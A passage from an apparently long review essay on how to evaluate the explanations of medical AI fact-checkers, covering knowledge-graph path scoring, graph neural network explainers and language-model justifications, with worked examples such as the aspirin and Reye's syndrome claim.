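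Completeness is harder to test because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. One method is to hide the verdict and ask an expert to reach a verdict from the explanation alone, noting every fact or step they had to supply. This finds gaps in the argument, but finding missing evidence takes an independent search. A long explanation can still be incomplete. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), models judging whether statements were misinformation often included steps that contributed nothing to the verdict, even when the verdict was right.

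ERASER's comprehensiveness score does not measure completeness in this sense. In Ji and colleagues' aspirin example, an explanation that quoted every passage behind the text checker's score could rate highly on comprehensiveness and still omit Reye's syndrome, the one fact a doctor needed.

Bolla and colleagues tested stability by asking each question ten times and having a language model reword it three ways. One rewording of a question about a newborn with a heart defect changed the diagnosis, although the clinical details were meant to stay the same. Wallat and colleagues suggest also adding irrelevant documents to see whether the citations change.

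Testers should compare the sources and steps in a fact-checker's explanations rather than the wording, because two explanations can sound alike but cite different studies. When an explanation changes, testers also need to find out whether the explanation or the checker itself is unstable. If rewording a claim makes the checker rely on a different study, a faithful explanation has to change too.

Consistent answers are not a sign that a model's explanation is faithful. In Bolla and colleagues' experiment, the more consistently a model gave the same answer, the less that answer tended to depend on the concepts the model cited.

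### Four hard cases

An explanation can be faithful even when the reasoning it describes is bad. Suppose a checker has learned that online claims containing "safe for children" are usually false, so it refutes all of them and gives that rule as its explanation. The explanation is faithful and probably stable but medically worthless. It is still useful because a doctor can see that the verdict deserves no weight, and a tester can predict that the checker will also reject true claims containing the phrase, such as those about paracetamol. A well-written explanation about Reye's syndrome would have hidden this fault.

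Conversely, an explanation can give a sound argument that the checker never used. Suppose the checker refutes the aspirin claim from memory, then finds a current guideline and quotes it accurately. A tester could detect this by editing the guideline to recommend aspirin. If the checker still answers "refuted" and cites the edited guideline, the citation did not produce the verdict. The original guideline is still a good reason to avoid aspirin, and the doctor can act on it.

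A checker might also reach the right verdict from a retracted study, for example by refuting the aspirin claim with a trial whose authors invented their data. The explanation may be faithful, stable and convincing, but it isn't sound, because invented data cannot justify the verdict. The verdict would still be marked correct against a dataset of claims and labels. To catch the problem, someone has to check the sources against a list of retractions.

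Finally, two valid reasoning paths may lead to the same verdict. One checker might refute the aspirin claim using the case-control studies of the 1980s and another using a current guideline, and both explanations can be sound and faithful. This is a problem for tests that assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind much of the research. It is also a problem for tests that compare an explanation with a single reference explanation written by an expert. A stability test should accept a switch between two sound paths but record it, because one path may fail later.

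### Is soundness enough?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the best case for ignoring faithfulness. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone with a single decision only if it lets them verify the answer. If software draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check it by following the line, regardless of how the software found it. They classified 29 results from earlier experiments and found five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either could alone. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. The pattern is striking, though the classification was their own and few of the tasks were medical.

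The argument is even stronger for a fact-checker. If a current guideline warns against giving aspirin to a child, the claim that the child can take it is false, regardless of how the software found the guideline. Experts can check directly whether the guideline contradicts the claim, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Insisting on faithfulness could also make a checker less useful. Wallat and colleagues say that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation. If the checker answered the aspirin claim from memory, the doctor would then not be shown the guideline, even though it is valid.

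Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The second claim is too strong for AI fact-checking, because a doctor who has read the guideline and confirmed that it applies is acting on the guideline rather than on the model's account of its own reasoning.

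But soundness alone is not enough. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is closest. A route drawn to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the other two are farther away. Similarly, when studies conflict, a checker could quote one good trial accurately and leave out three better ones, and the doctor could not tell from the quotation. A verdict of "not enough evidence" is even harder to verify, since no quotation can show that a search was thorough.

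A clinician needs completeness as well as soundness, and can judge completeness only with a true record of the search. Such a record is a limited kind of faithfulness, and it is much easier to provide than an account of the model's reasoning because the software can save the queries it ran and the documents it opened, without relying on a language model to describe them. Stability matters less to a doctor who checks one claim once, though a verdict that changes with a small rewording gives the doctor good reason to distrust it. Plausibility matters only because the explanation has to be clear enough to use, and persuasiveness beyond that is a risk.

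Fok and Weld's argument also assumes that people verify the AI's answer. A doctor who glances at a citation without reading the guideline is relying on the AI fact-checker, so someone else needs to have shown that it is reliable.

An auditor, such as a hospital safety team or a regulator, has to predict how the checker will behave on claims nobody has tested, and needs faithful and stable explanations to do so. An auditor who sees a sound argument for every verdict in a sample cannot tell whether the checker reasons well or decides from memory and finds good citations afterwards. The difference will matter when the medical evidence changes and the model's memory does not. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, likewise want tests of faithfulness and stability as part of the minimum evidence for explanations in their field,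 along with studies of whether the explanations improve doctors' decisions.

Faithful citations would also help when a journal retracts a study, because the auditor could search for the study and withdraw the verdicts that depended on it. If the checker added its citations after reaching its verdicts, the search would flag some verdicts that never depended on the study and miss others that did.

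## Knowledge-graph checkers and when a path counts as an explanation

Clinicians can more easily notice what a checker missed if they can see an accurate record of its search. A knowledge-graph checker can provide this record without extra work, because the chain of edges it displays can be the same chain it used to judge the claim. In many recent systems, however, a neural network reaches the verdict and a second program looks for a path afterwards. Even a path that the checker did use does not necessarily give a medical reason for the verdict.

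### Checkers that search for a path

Researchers were using knowledge graphs to check facts well before chatbots. Nikopensius, Mayank and colleagues summarise the early work in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Fact-checking* (2023). Ciampaglia and colleagues treated a claim as true if an edge or a short path joined its two entities. They gave less weight to paths through very general nodes, since a node such as "human" connects almost everything. Shiralkar and colleagues later combined several paths instead of relying on one.

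Nikopensius and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to find the paths itself. It starts at the first entity in the claim, takes three steps and earns a reward if it reaches the correct second entity. After training, it collects up to ten of the most promising paths, and each path counts as a vote for the entity where it ends. The verdict is "true" if the winning entity is the one named in the claim.

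A reader who sees one of those paths therefore sees one vote. The method also suits facts with a single right answer, such as a person's nationality, which was one of the test tasks. Medicine has fewer such facts. For example, the claim that aspirin treats fever can be true even if most of the paths from aspirin lead to headache.

Some systems use a graph, but no path in it decides the verdict. Lourenço, Paes and colleagues (2026) tested one such system on political and general claims in *KG-CRAFT*. The graph only helps to generate questions, and a language model gives the verdict.

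### How FAITH scores a claim

FAITH, the medical checker that Zhou and colleagues built on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), is a direct descendant of the early path-search methods. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in an answer and then the relations between them, which gives a set of triples. The prompt includes five examples by clinicians, asks several times for claims the model has missed, and tells it to reread its own list with suspicion.
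2. FAITH matches each entity to a concept in UMLS and drops any claim with an unmatched entity.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two entities. Searching every path in so large a graph would take too long.
4. It scores the path.
5. It averages the scores of all the claims to get a score for the whole answer, but keeps the individual scores.

The score for a path is a similarity divided by a cost:

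score = S ÷ (sum of the costs of the edges)

S measures how similar the relations on the path are to the relation in the claim. FAITH represents the meaning of each relation as a list of numbers, scores each path relation's similarity to the claim's relation from −1 to 1, and averages the scores.

The penalty for an edge depends on u, a measure of how often its relation occurs together with the claim's relation in the graph. The last edge on the path has a penalty of 1/u. Every earlier edge has a penalty of e^(100 × PR)/u, where PR is the PageRank of the node it leads to. PageRank measures how central a node is, so a path through a hub gets a larger penalty.

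Suppose that S is 0.8 and u is 0.5 throughout:

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct edge | 0.8 ÷ (1/0.5) = 0.8 ÷ 2 | 0.40 |
| Two edges through a node with PageRank 0.001 | 0.8 ÷ (1.105/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 0.8 ÷ 4.21 | 0.19 |
| Two edges through a hub with PageRank 0.01 | 0.8 ÷ (2.718/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 0.8 ÷ 7.44 | 0.11 |

An extra edge halves the score, and a hub nearly halves it again. In practice, path length probably matters much more than hubs. PageRanks normally add up to 1 across a graph, so the average in a graph of 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003. A two-edge path through an average node would score 0.20, and even the node in the second row is more than 3,000 times as central as the average.

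A positive score means agreement with the graph and a negative score means contradiction. The size of the score shows how tightly the graph connects the two entities, not how strong the evidence is. A rare harm that good studies have established could score lower than a common but weak association.

The average score for a whole answer needs even more caution. If nine harmless claims score 0.40 and one dangerous claim scores −0.40, the answer still averages 0.32.

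### How FAITH's scores compare with clinicians' judgements

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice, to grade answers to 16 medical questions. Each question had an answer from GPT-4o, one from the smaller model Llama 3.1 and an official answer. Each clinician graded five answers, and at least two clinicians graded each answer. Their agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.64).

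FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' grades, which accounts for about half of the variation in the grades. BLEU-4, an older measure that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.081. FAITH's result is good for a method that needs no reference answer, although 16 questions is a small sample.

The scores were also useful for deciding when to withhold a model's answer. Withholding GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers to medical exam questions raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than withholding its lowest-confidence answers did.

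To test the explanations, the researchers asked the clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they had graded below full marks for accuracy. FAITH picked out these claims with an F1 score of 0.62. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores. This result may be less impressive than it sounds, because in an answer with ten claims, five chosen at random would include the marked one half the time.

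Zhou and colleagues call this "faithfulness to medical consensus". In the terms used here, it is a partial test of soundness, because the clinicians judged claims but were not asked whether a path was a good reason for its score, so FAITH could point to the right claim and still display a useless path.

The stability tests have a similar gap. When GPT-4o reworded each answer ten times, FAITH's scores typically varied by only about 1.4% of their average. However, GPT-4o had instructions to keep the medical terms and the relations between them, which are all that FAITH uses. A patient who rewords a claim will rarely keep both the same.

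The researchers also tested the effect of damaging the graph. Performance fell when they deleted a fifth of the nodes and when they added false edges equal to a fifth of the total. They do not report a fall from deleting a fifth of the edges, perhaps because the graph is so dense that there is usually another short path. The new path might give a similar score, but it would be a different explanation.

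### The aspirin claim as a path

FAITH's path is faithful to its score by construction, because the formula uses only that path. Few explanations in this field have this guarantee, but it covers only the steps after extraction, and the problem with the aspirin claim arises earlier.

A medical vocabulary may have no single concept for "children with viral infections". FAITH would then label the claim unverifiable, unless the language model had shortened the phrase to "viral infection". If it had, the path would faithfully explain the score of a broader claim that also covers adults.

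Suppose that FAITH searches for a path from aspirin to viral infection. Two short ones are plausible:

- Aspirin treats fever, and fever is a symptom of viral infection.
- Aspirin is associated with Reye's syndrome, and viral infection triggers Reye's syndrome.

Both paths have two edges, but a search for one shortest path returns only one of them. If it returns the path through fever, the doctor sees a chain that is true but irrelevant, with no sign that the other path exists.

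An expert would want the path through Reye's syndrome, but the formula cannot use it properly. Suppose "is associated with" has a similarity of 0.3 to "is safe for", and "triggers" has a similarity of 0.1. The average is 0.2, and with u at 0.5 the score is about 0.05. Because the score is positive, it counts as slight agreement with a dangerous claim. A doctor rejects the claim because Reye's syndrome can kill a child, but the only fact the formula uses about the node is its PageRank, which does not measure how harmful a disease is.

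Similarity may also fail to distinguish opposite relations. Zhou and colleagues added it to the formula because "indication" and "contraindication" mean different things when they join the same two entities. But software that represents meaning as numbers often rates opposites as similar, because people use them in similar sentences. If the similarity between the two relations were 0.7, a direct "contraindicated" edge would give the claim "aspirin is indicated for this disease" a score of 0.35, not far below the 0.40 in the first row of the table. Averaging makes this worse on longer paths, since a relation at 0.8 can outweigh one at −0.2. A simple rule that a contraindication refutes a claim of safety would be cruder but much easier for a doctor to check.

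Even a correct edge in a knowledge graph may leave out the dose and the patients' age, and may lack a date and a source. If the edge came from a medical vocabulary, tracing it back may lead to a dictionary entry, which gives the doctor no evidence to appraise.

The last problem is that the graph may have no edge for a true claim. A new side effect may be real and well documented before anyone adds it to a graph. FAITH would look for a longer path between the drug and the side effect and give the claim a low score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the graph can make true claims look false. A doctor could easily read the low score as evidence about the drug when it only reflects a missing edge.

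### Adding text to the graph

If graphs have gaps and lack detail, an obvious remedy is to check each claim against text as well. MedRAGChecker, the system by Ji and colleagues that got the aspirin claim right, combines the two scores on a logarithmic scale:

logit(combined) = β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and β sets the weight of the text score. The text score of 0.93 has a logit of 2.59, and the graph score of 0.05 has a logit of −2.94. The published result of 0.18 requires a β of about 0.26, so the graph score had roughly three times as much weight as the text score.

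The system uses this formula only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. Otherwise it ignores the graph. Ji and colleagues call this selective gating, and 12.3% of the claims they could link to a graph met both conditions. The graph therefore acts as a safety check on claims that the text seems to support, but it cannot help when the text checker wrongly rejects a true claim.

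The gate treats a low graph score as a sign of conflict, but a low score means only that the system found little to connect the claim's two entities, so the problem of the missing edge returns. The researchers tried two graphs. For DRKG, a graph built to find new uses for drugs, they used a scoring method called TransE, which represents entities as points in space and relations as shifts between them. A claim scores well if the shift from its first entity lands close to its second. For BioPortal, a large collection of medical vocabularies, the score is 0.9 if one entity appears among the other's listed properties, 0.8 if a mapping between vocabularies connects them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share broader categories.

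As the paper describes it, the BioPortal rule assigns the same 0.9 to an entry under "contraindication" as to one under "indication", so a recorded warning could count as support for the claim that a drug is safe.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the aspirin example with a small diagram that runs from aspirin to Reye's syndrome, and from there to children as the group at risk and viral infection as the trigger. It is an excellent explanation for a doctor, but neither scoring method follows a chain of edges like this one, so the checker did not use that reasoning. The diagram also shows a score of −0.70 for the graph, although scores elsewhere in the paper run from 0 to 1.

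The results depended heavily on the graph. With text alone, the system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding DRKG raised this to 34.2%, and adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues attributed the difference to coverage, because DRKG contained 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims and BioPortal 94.2%. That is plausible, but the two versions also scored claims differently, and only the BioPortal version used the gate. A lower contradiction rate is also not necessarily more accurate.

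The researchers therefore asked human judges to assess the claims on which the text-only and combined versions disagreed. They report that the judges agreed with the combined version 69.8% of the time and with the text-only version 63.4% of the time. These figures cannot both be right as described. At most one version can match the human label on each claim, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

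A graph is most helpful for claims that rest on well-defined facts about named drugs. When the graph and the text checker disagreed, the graph corrected the text checker in 72% of 47 cases about side effects and 68% of 63 about treatments, but in only 51% of cases about genes and diseases. For general lifestyle advice, it made matters worse in 23% of 58 cases, often because of a loose match between broad categories.

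*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) handles missing edges better. The system splits an answer into triples and checks each one separately against the retrieved text and a graph that the drug company Novo Nordisk built from papers, patents and clinical trials. It then tells the user whether the text, the graph, both or neither supports the triple, and it labels contradictions separately. If the graph has no relevant edge, the triple is "unsupported", which might mean a mistake, a new discovery or a gap in the graph.

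Keeping the two sources apart is more useful to a doctor than MedRAGChecker's single number. González and colleagues found that about 10% of the SciFact claims labelled as unsupported or contradicted were supported only by the graph. One was the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, which is well established but was not shown in the abstract paired with it. A doctor who sees that a claim's support is "graph only" knows to look for a better citation.

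When TripleCheck finds no matching edge, it retrieves documents that mention both entities and uses a language model to judge whether they support the triple. The label "supported by the graph" may therefore rest on a language model's reading of an abstract rather than on an edge in the graph. TripleCheck makes the evidence available, so a careful user can check which it was.

TripleCheck achieved an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact without training on that dataset. Four other models that also had no such training scored between 0.40 and 0.79, so the extra detail did not reduce accuracy much or improve it.

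Triples can misrepresent the claim they come from. In one SciFact claim, a protein represses another protein, RhoA, "in response to SRC activation". TripleCheck turned this into two triples, one of which has SRC activation inducing the first protein, a relation that isn't in the original sentence. A doctor could spot the change only if the interface showed the sentence next to the triples.

### Verdicts from graph neural networks

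A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates that list in steps, using the numbers of the node's neighbours. After a few steps, each node's numbers reflect a whole neighbourhood, and the network makes its prediction from these numbers rather than by searching for a path. Thousands of edges may each contribute a little to the prediction, so there may be no single path to display.

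*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge graphs for fact-checking. A language model extracts triples from both the claim and the document it is checked against. A graph neural network condenses each set of triples into numbers, and a second language model receives these along with the full text and answers "support" or "unsupport". Adding the graph to Llama 3.3 70B raised its average accuracy across seven datasets from 65.3% to 71.1%. The medical results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.4% on SciFact but fell from 76.9% to 73.6% on PUBHEALTH, where the texts are short and the model did well enough without a graph.

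GraphCheck displays its network's attention weights as an explanation. These weights determine how much information each node takes from each neighbour. In Chen and colleagues' example, the two edges with the heaviest weights represent the facts that Erica Pan is California's state epidemiologist and that she recommended pausing the use of a Moderna vaccine. A person would need these facts to check the claim, and the researchers present them as the relationships that the model relies on.

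Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. The weights are part of the calculation, unlike an account that a second program reconstructs later. But a weight shows how much information a node took from a neighbour and doesn't show how the network used it afterwards. Later steps can cancel that information out, and a network can sometimes reach the same answer with quite different weights.

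The language model that gives GraphCheck's verdict also reads the whole document, so it could reach its answer from the sentence about Erica Pan and ignore the graph. Deleting the heavily weighted edges, and comparing the effect with deleting other edges, would help show whether the verdict depends on them. A single example in which the heavy edges look sensible shows only that the explanation is plausible.

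### Finding an explanation afterwards

The alternative to reading the network's weights is to experiment on it. GNNExplainer, one of the best-known tools of this kind, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, give its objective as

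MI = H(Y) − H(Y | subgraph)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and MI is mutual information, or how much information the subgraph gives about the prediction Y. The first term is fixed, so the best subgraph leaves the least uncertainty. If the network gives a link between a drug and a disease a probability of 0.95 from subgraph A alone, the remaining entropy is 0.29 bits. If it gives a probability of 0.60 from subgraph B, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so A is the better explanation. GNNExplainer gives each edge an adjustable weight rather than trying every subgraph. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to preserve the prediction, with a penalty for keeping too many edges.

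This finds a subgraph that is enough to reproduce a prediction, but the network may have relied on something else when it had the whole graph. The subgraph can also be a tangle of edges that means little to a doctor.

Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues consider only simple paths from the disease to the drug. Their system, XAIPath, lists the paths, runs the network on each one as if it were the whole graph, and ranks them by the probability the network gives to the link between disease and drug. The number of paths grows quickly with their length. Between diabetes and the drug albiglutide there were 33 paths of length four and 892,956 of length six, which took about 44 hours to find and score. Removing nodes with more than 1,000 neighbours and grouping similar paths cut the time to about 44 minutes, but risked discarding the right path.

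To see whether the top path made biological sense, the researchers compared it with mechanisms that experts had written for known treatments. The basic version ranked the expert's path first in 52% of 82 cases. The faster version did so in 71% of 62 cases, but the basic version scored 70% on the same 62. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from losing 20 difficult cases, although the researchers credit better ranking.

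Some of the top paths were poor reasons. One relied on the idea that if two drugs treat the same disease, and one of them also treats a second disease, the other might too. That is a reasonable hunch for a researcher looking for ideas, but it doesn't justify telling a doctor that a claim is supported. The researchers could find no biological logic in the path for a cancer drug that the network had proposed for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. They point out that seeing an illogical path is useful because it gives a scientist grounds to drop the candidate.

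The TxGNN system also predicts which existing drugs might treat or harm people with a given disease. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, used a method called GraphMask to give every edge in its graph an importance between 0 and 1, and then displayed paths made of important edges. Both teams tested whether their explanations were faithful and stable:

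| Test | TxGNN | XAIPath |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the important edges | Performance fell from 0.890 to 0.886 | No overall figure |
| Remove the important edges | Performance fell from 0.890 to 0.628 | Performance fell from 0.991 to 0.945 |
| Disturb the graph | Importance scores were more stable than those of GNNExplainer and two other methods | Top path unchanged in 98.2% of cases after removing 10% of nodes, and in 62.8% after replacing 10% of edges |

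The two systems use different graphs and different measures of performance, so readers can learn little by comparing the numbers in the two columns. The numbers within each column are also weaker evidence than they seem.

TxGNN's results look excellent, but the "important" edges made up an average of 14.9% of the graph, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 8 million edges. The test shows that GraphMask can separate useful edges from useless ones in bulk, but not that the three or four edges on a doctor's screen produced the prediction.

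XAIPath's test is closer to what a user sees, because it removed only the edges of the top path, about three per prediction. Performance stayed high without them. For the network's ten top-ranked drugs for malaria, removing the path lowered the score by an average of 5.33%, and for one drug by only 0.05%, so the network evidently had plenty of other support for its predictions. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues conclude that these paths are necessary for the network's performance, but the size of the effect suggests something weaker. They also don't test the effect of removing three other edges, so some of the drop might have occurred whichever edges were removed.

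On stability, the researchers stress that when the top path changed, the new one usually had the same types of node, such as one gene in place of another. The nodes themselves overlapped much less, with an average similarity of 0.48, where 1 means identical. In a path of four nodes, the drug and the disease always match, so changing one of the two nodes between them gives 0.60 and changing both gives 0.33. These changes matter because a biologist would regard a different gene as a different mechanism. If replacing a tenth of the edges changes the explanation in more than a third of cases, a doctor should treat the path as one possible explanation among several.

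XAIPath produces paths, whereas GNNExplainer and similar tools produced general subgraphs, so a direct comparison was not possible. Hospitals still have no common test for deciding which explainer to trust.

### What experts made of the paths

Huang and colleagues went further than most by testing their paths with intended users. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each assessed 16 of TxGNN's predictions that a drug would treat a disease, 12 of which were correct. Participants' accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher when they could see the paths. They also took longer, apparently because they were comparing the paths with what they already knew. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and eight said they would not rely on the predictions alone.

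This is the best evidence so far that experts can use graph paths. The extra time they took is encouraging because it suggests they were reading the paths. But the accuracy result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and only four of the predictions were wrong, so the study cannot show much about whether paths help people reject a wrong prediction. The participants were also judging research ideas, for which a chain of drug, gene and disease is the right kind of reason, whereas a doctor deciding whether a child can take aspirin needs to know what happened to children who took it.

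One of the paper's examples shows how persuasive a path can be. TxGNN ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder that delays speech and is linked to autism. A sedative seems a poor choice for an underdeveloped brain. The path ran through a gene connected with autism, and Huang and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that the drug might reduce susceptibility to autism and improve brain function. They then found anecdotes and some clinical studies in which zolpidem had briefly roused people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders. They may be right, but edges that only connect a drug with a gene, and the gene with a disease, are as consistent with harm as with benefit, and the researchers supplied the direction of the effect themselves.

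González and colleagues asked one biomedical researcher to review 30 claims with TripleCheck's evidence. The researcher liked seeing which parts of an answer had support. They wanted the interface to highlight each triple in the source text and to hide detail until a user asked for it. They also noticed that some claims labelled as supported in SciFact had no real support in their abstracts.

When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher treated the graph as the more objective source and assumed that the claim was sound and the search had missed something. But software had built the graph by extracting relationships from papers, patents and trial records, and it can misread a sentence in those sources just as it can in an answer. On a screen, an edge looks like a settled fact whether it came from a guideline or was extracted from a patent by software.

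## Neural and language-model checkers and the reasons they give

Checkers that work from text give their reasons in words, which doctors can read more easily than a chain of graph edges. These reasons take four main forms, which many systems combine: highlighted sentences from the evidence, written justifications, step-by-step reasoning and citations.

Highlighted sentences are the simplest kind of reason a checker gives. A classifier such as VeriSci copies the sentences it selects, so it can't misquote them, but the doctor has to work out how they relate to the claim. A sentence can also mislead on its own. For example, the Kawasaki disease trial's conclusion about high-dose aspirin would be misleading if the checker left out the low doses that followed.

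Language models write the other three. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first. Even then, it may not be what led to the verdict. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an explanation generated this way is a series of probable tokens, and nothing in the process guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer.

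### CER's written justifications

In CER, a system by Barone and colleagues, the language model Mixtral 8x22B writes a justification of up to 200 words. A smaller classifier then reads the claim, evidence and justification and chooses the label.

In the prompt, the developers tell the model that it is a doctor and should rely only on the retrieved evidence. They also include the instruction "Use it but don't refer to it in your answer." The resulting justifications read well but are hard to check. For the claim that folate deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid, the justification describes the mechanism and includes a correlation that "studies have reported," without naming any. A doctor would have to match each statement to an abstract by hand. The developers could fix this by changing one line of the prompt.

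Mixtral sometimes ignores the instruction, with better results. When asked whether pine wood improves sleep, it wrote that the text it received mentioned the smell of some pines relieving stress but did not connect pine wood with sleep. From this answer, the doctor can see what the search found and which step is missing.

The best versions of CER achieved F1 scores of 69.9 on HealthFC, 62.2 on SciFact and 95.2 on BioASQ-7b, a collection of 745 biomedical claims. The BioASQ score is only 4.9 points above the 90.3 that the paper gives for a program that answers "true" every time, which scores so high because about 82% of the BioASQ claims are true.

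The HealthFC score fell from 69.9 to 39.1 when the prompt no longer asked for a justification, to 33.3 when it no longer told the model that it was a doctor, and to 40.1 when it no longer included the evidence. The first drop suggests that writing a justification improves the verdict. But it seems unlikely that the role matters more than the evidence, so the classifier may just do badly whenever the justifications differ in style from the ones it learned from.

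The classifier seems to use the justifications. When a medical language model called Palmyra wrote them instead of Mixtral, the best BioASQ score fell from 95.2 to 75.6. However, the language model starts each justification with its own label ("Yes", "No" or "NEI", for not enough information), so the classifier could be relying on that label and ignoring the argument. In the experiments, the justification step used 20 retrieved sentences while the classifier used only four, so a justification may also cite a finding that the classifier never saw directly. Barone and colleagues didn't ask doctors to rate the justifications, so their results, though informative about the verdicts, provide very little evidence about the reasons.

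### Checking a claim through a series of questions

*Step-by-Step Fact Verification System for Medical Claims with Explainable Reasoning* (Vladika, Hacajová and Matthes, 2025) describes a checker that shows more of its intermediate steps. A language model generates a question about the claim, receives an answer and then assesses whether there is enough information for a verdict. It can generate up to five questions before returning "supported" or "refuted" with a short explanation. The answers come either from the first five results of a web search or from what the model learned in training.

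For the claim that EMDR, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, works similarly to exposure therapy, GPT-4o mini generated questions about how EMDR works, what exposure therapy consists of, how the two are similar, how they differ and how their outcomes compare. A doctor can follow these questions easily and see which questions are missing.

The table compares the system's F1 scores with those of an older design that retrieves evidence once and classifies the claim. CoVERT is a collection of COVID-19 claims from Twitter. The last column is calculated from the number of supported claims in each dataset, assuming that "supported" is the positive answer in the F1 score.

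| Dataset | Older design | Question-by-question system | Answering "supported" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthFC | 76.5 | 80.8 | 76.4 |
| CoVERT | 82.5 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| SciFact | 82.7 | 87.6 | 79.4 |

The new system outperformed the older one on all three datasets, but on CoVERT it barely outperformed a program that never reads the claim. Vladika and colleagues also left out all claims labelled "not enough information", which make up more than half of HealthFC.

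Adding a logical formula to each question, such as Treats(aspirin, headache), raised the best HealthFC score to 81.7 but lowered the scores on the other two datasets. Informal tweets produced formulas such as Has(Person, Covid), which are too vague to guide a search. Triples cause similar problems for graph checkers.

On HealthFC, answers from GPT-4o mini's memory led to slightly better verdicts than web search did (80.8 against 79.6). This reflects well on the model's medical knowledge, but relying on memory makes the explanation worse. A step answered from memory can look just like one based on a guideline, yet the doctor has no document to open.

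The model's memory could also override the evidence. The researchers saw cases where the system answered "supported" even though all the evidence pointed to "refuted". A doctor who read the steps would notice the contradiction, which is a good reason to show the steps. Another common error is harder to spot. The model generated increasingly detailed questions about one part of a claim and neglected the rest, so each step could be correct even though the overall check was too narrow.

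### How often models reason as experts do

A checker can give the right verdict for a poor reason, and accuracy scores do not reveal this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared models' reasoning directly with that of experts on 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study and misrepresents it. For every claim, an expert review from the fact-checking site Health Feedback explained why the cited study did not support it.

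The comparison had four steps:

1. A model read the claim and the full study, gave a verdict and explained it in 3 to 10 sentences.
2. If the verdict was "incorrect", GPT-5 turned the explanation into a typed graph, which runs from the claim through the study's context and findings to the premises that expose the error and the name of the fallacy. It did the same with the expert's explanation. It had to copy the original wording.
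3. The researchers divided each graph into subgraphs, one for each type of fallacy.
4. A model's subgraph counted as human-aligned if it named the same fallacy as one of the expert's subgraphs and its parts meant roughly the same thing. Three language models scored the similarity from 0 to 5, and a 3 was enough.

In one example, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified a hasty generalisation. The model identified it too, but also identified a fallacy of exclusion, meaning that the claim left out relevant evidence. Only one of the model's two subgraphs therefore matched the expert's.

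A subgraph that matches nothing in the expert's review may still be good reasoning, so Ghafoor and colleagues put these subgraphs through three further tests:

- Grounding: does the study support what the subgraph says about it? GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part of the subgraph and answered them twice, once from the subgraph and once from the study. One of the researchers compared the answers.
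- Relevance: does the reasoning address the claim?
- Sufficiency: does it justify the verdict "incorrect"?

Three language models scored each subgraph's relevance and sufficiency from 0 to 2. A subgraph had to be grounded and score 2 on both to pass. The researchers accepted the subgraphs that passed and all the human-aligned ones.

| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
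| Verdict of "incorrect", averaged over three runs | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Claims with human-aligned reasoning | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Number of subgraphs | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Subgraphs that were human-aligned | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Subgraphs accepted | 81.6% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

The percentages in the second row are shares of all 84 claims, including those the model got wrong, so Claude Opus 4.7's 8.3% is low largely because it called fewer than half the claims incorrect. When it produced reasoning, that reasoning matched the experts' slightly more often than Qwen3-32B's did.

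Most of the models' subgraphs passed, so the low rates of alignment do not mean that the models usually reasoned badly. Some mismatches may only be disagreements about what to call a fallacy. Pairs of models agreed moderately on the fallacies they assigned to the same claim (kappa of 0.43 to 0.51). The human benchmark is also only one expert's explanation, and experts who judge the same evidence often explain it differently.

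Most of the subgraphs that failed were accurate but inadequate. For GPT-5, 6.3% of all subgraphs contained something the study did not support. Another 12% were supported by the study but did not fully meet the other tests, nearly always because they only partly justified the verdict. A doctor who checked only that the quotations were accurate would miss this second group.

The study is seriously limited because all the claims were false, so a model that called every health claim incorrect would get a perfect score for its verdicts. All three models called more claims incorrect when they had no study to read (77% to 85%) than when they had the full text. They may have recognised well-known misinformation, or they may tend to call health claims incorrect whether or not they are true. Testing them on true claims as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

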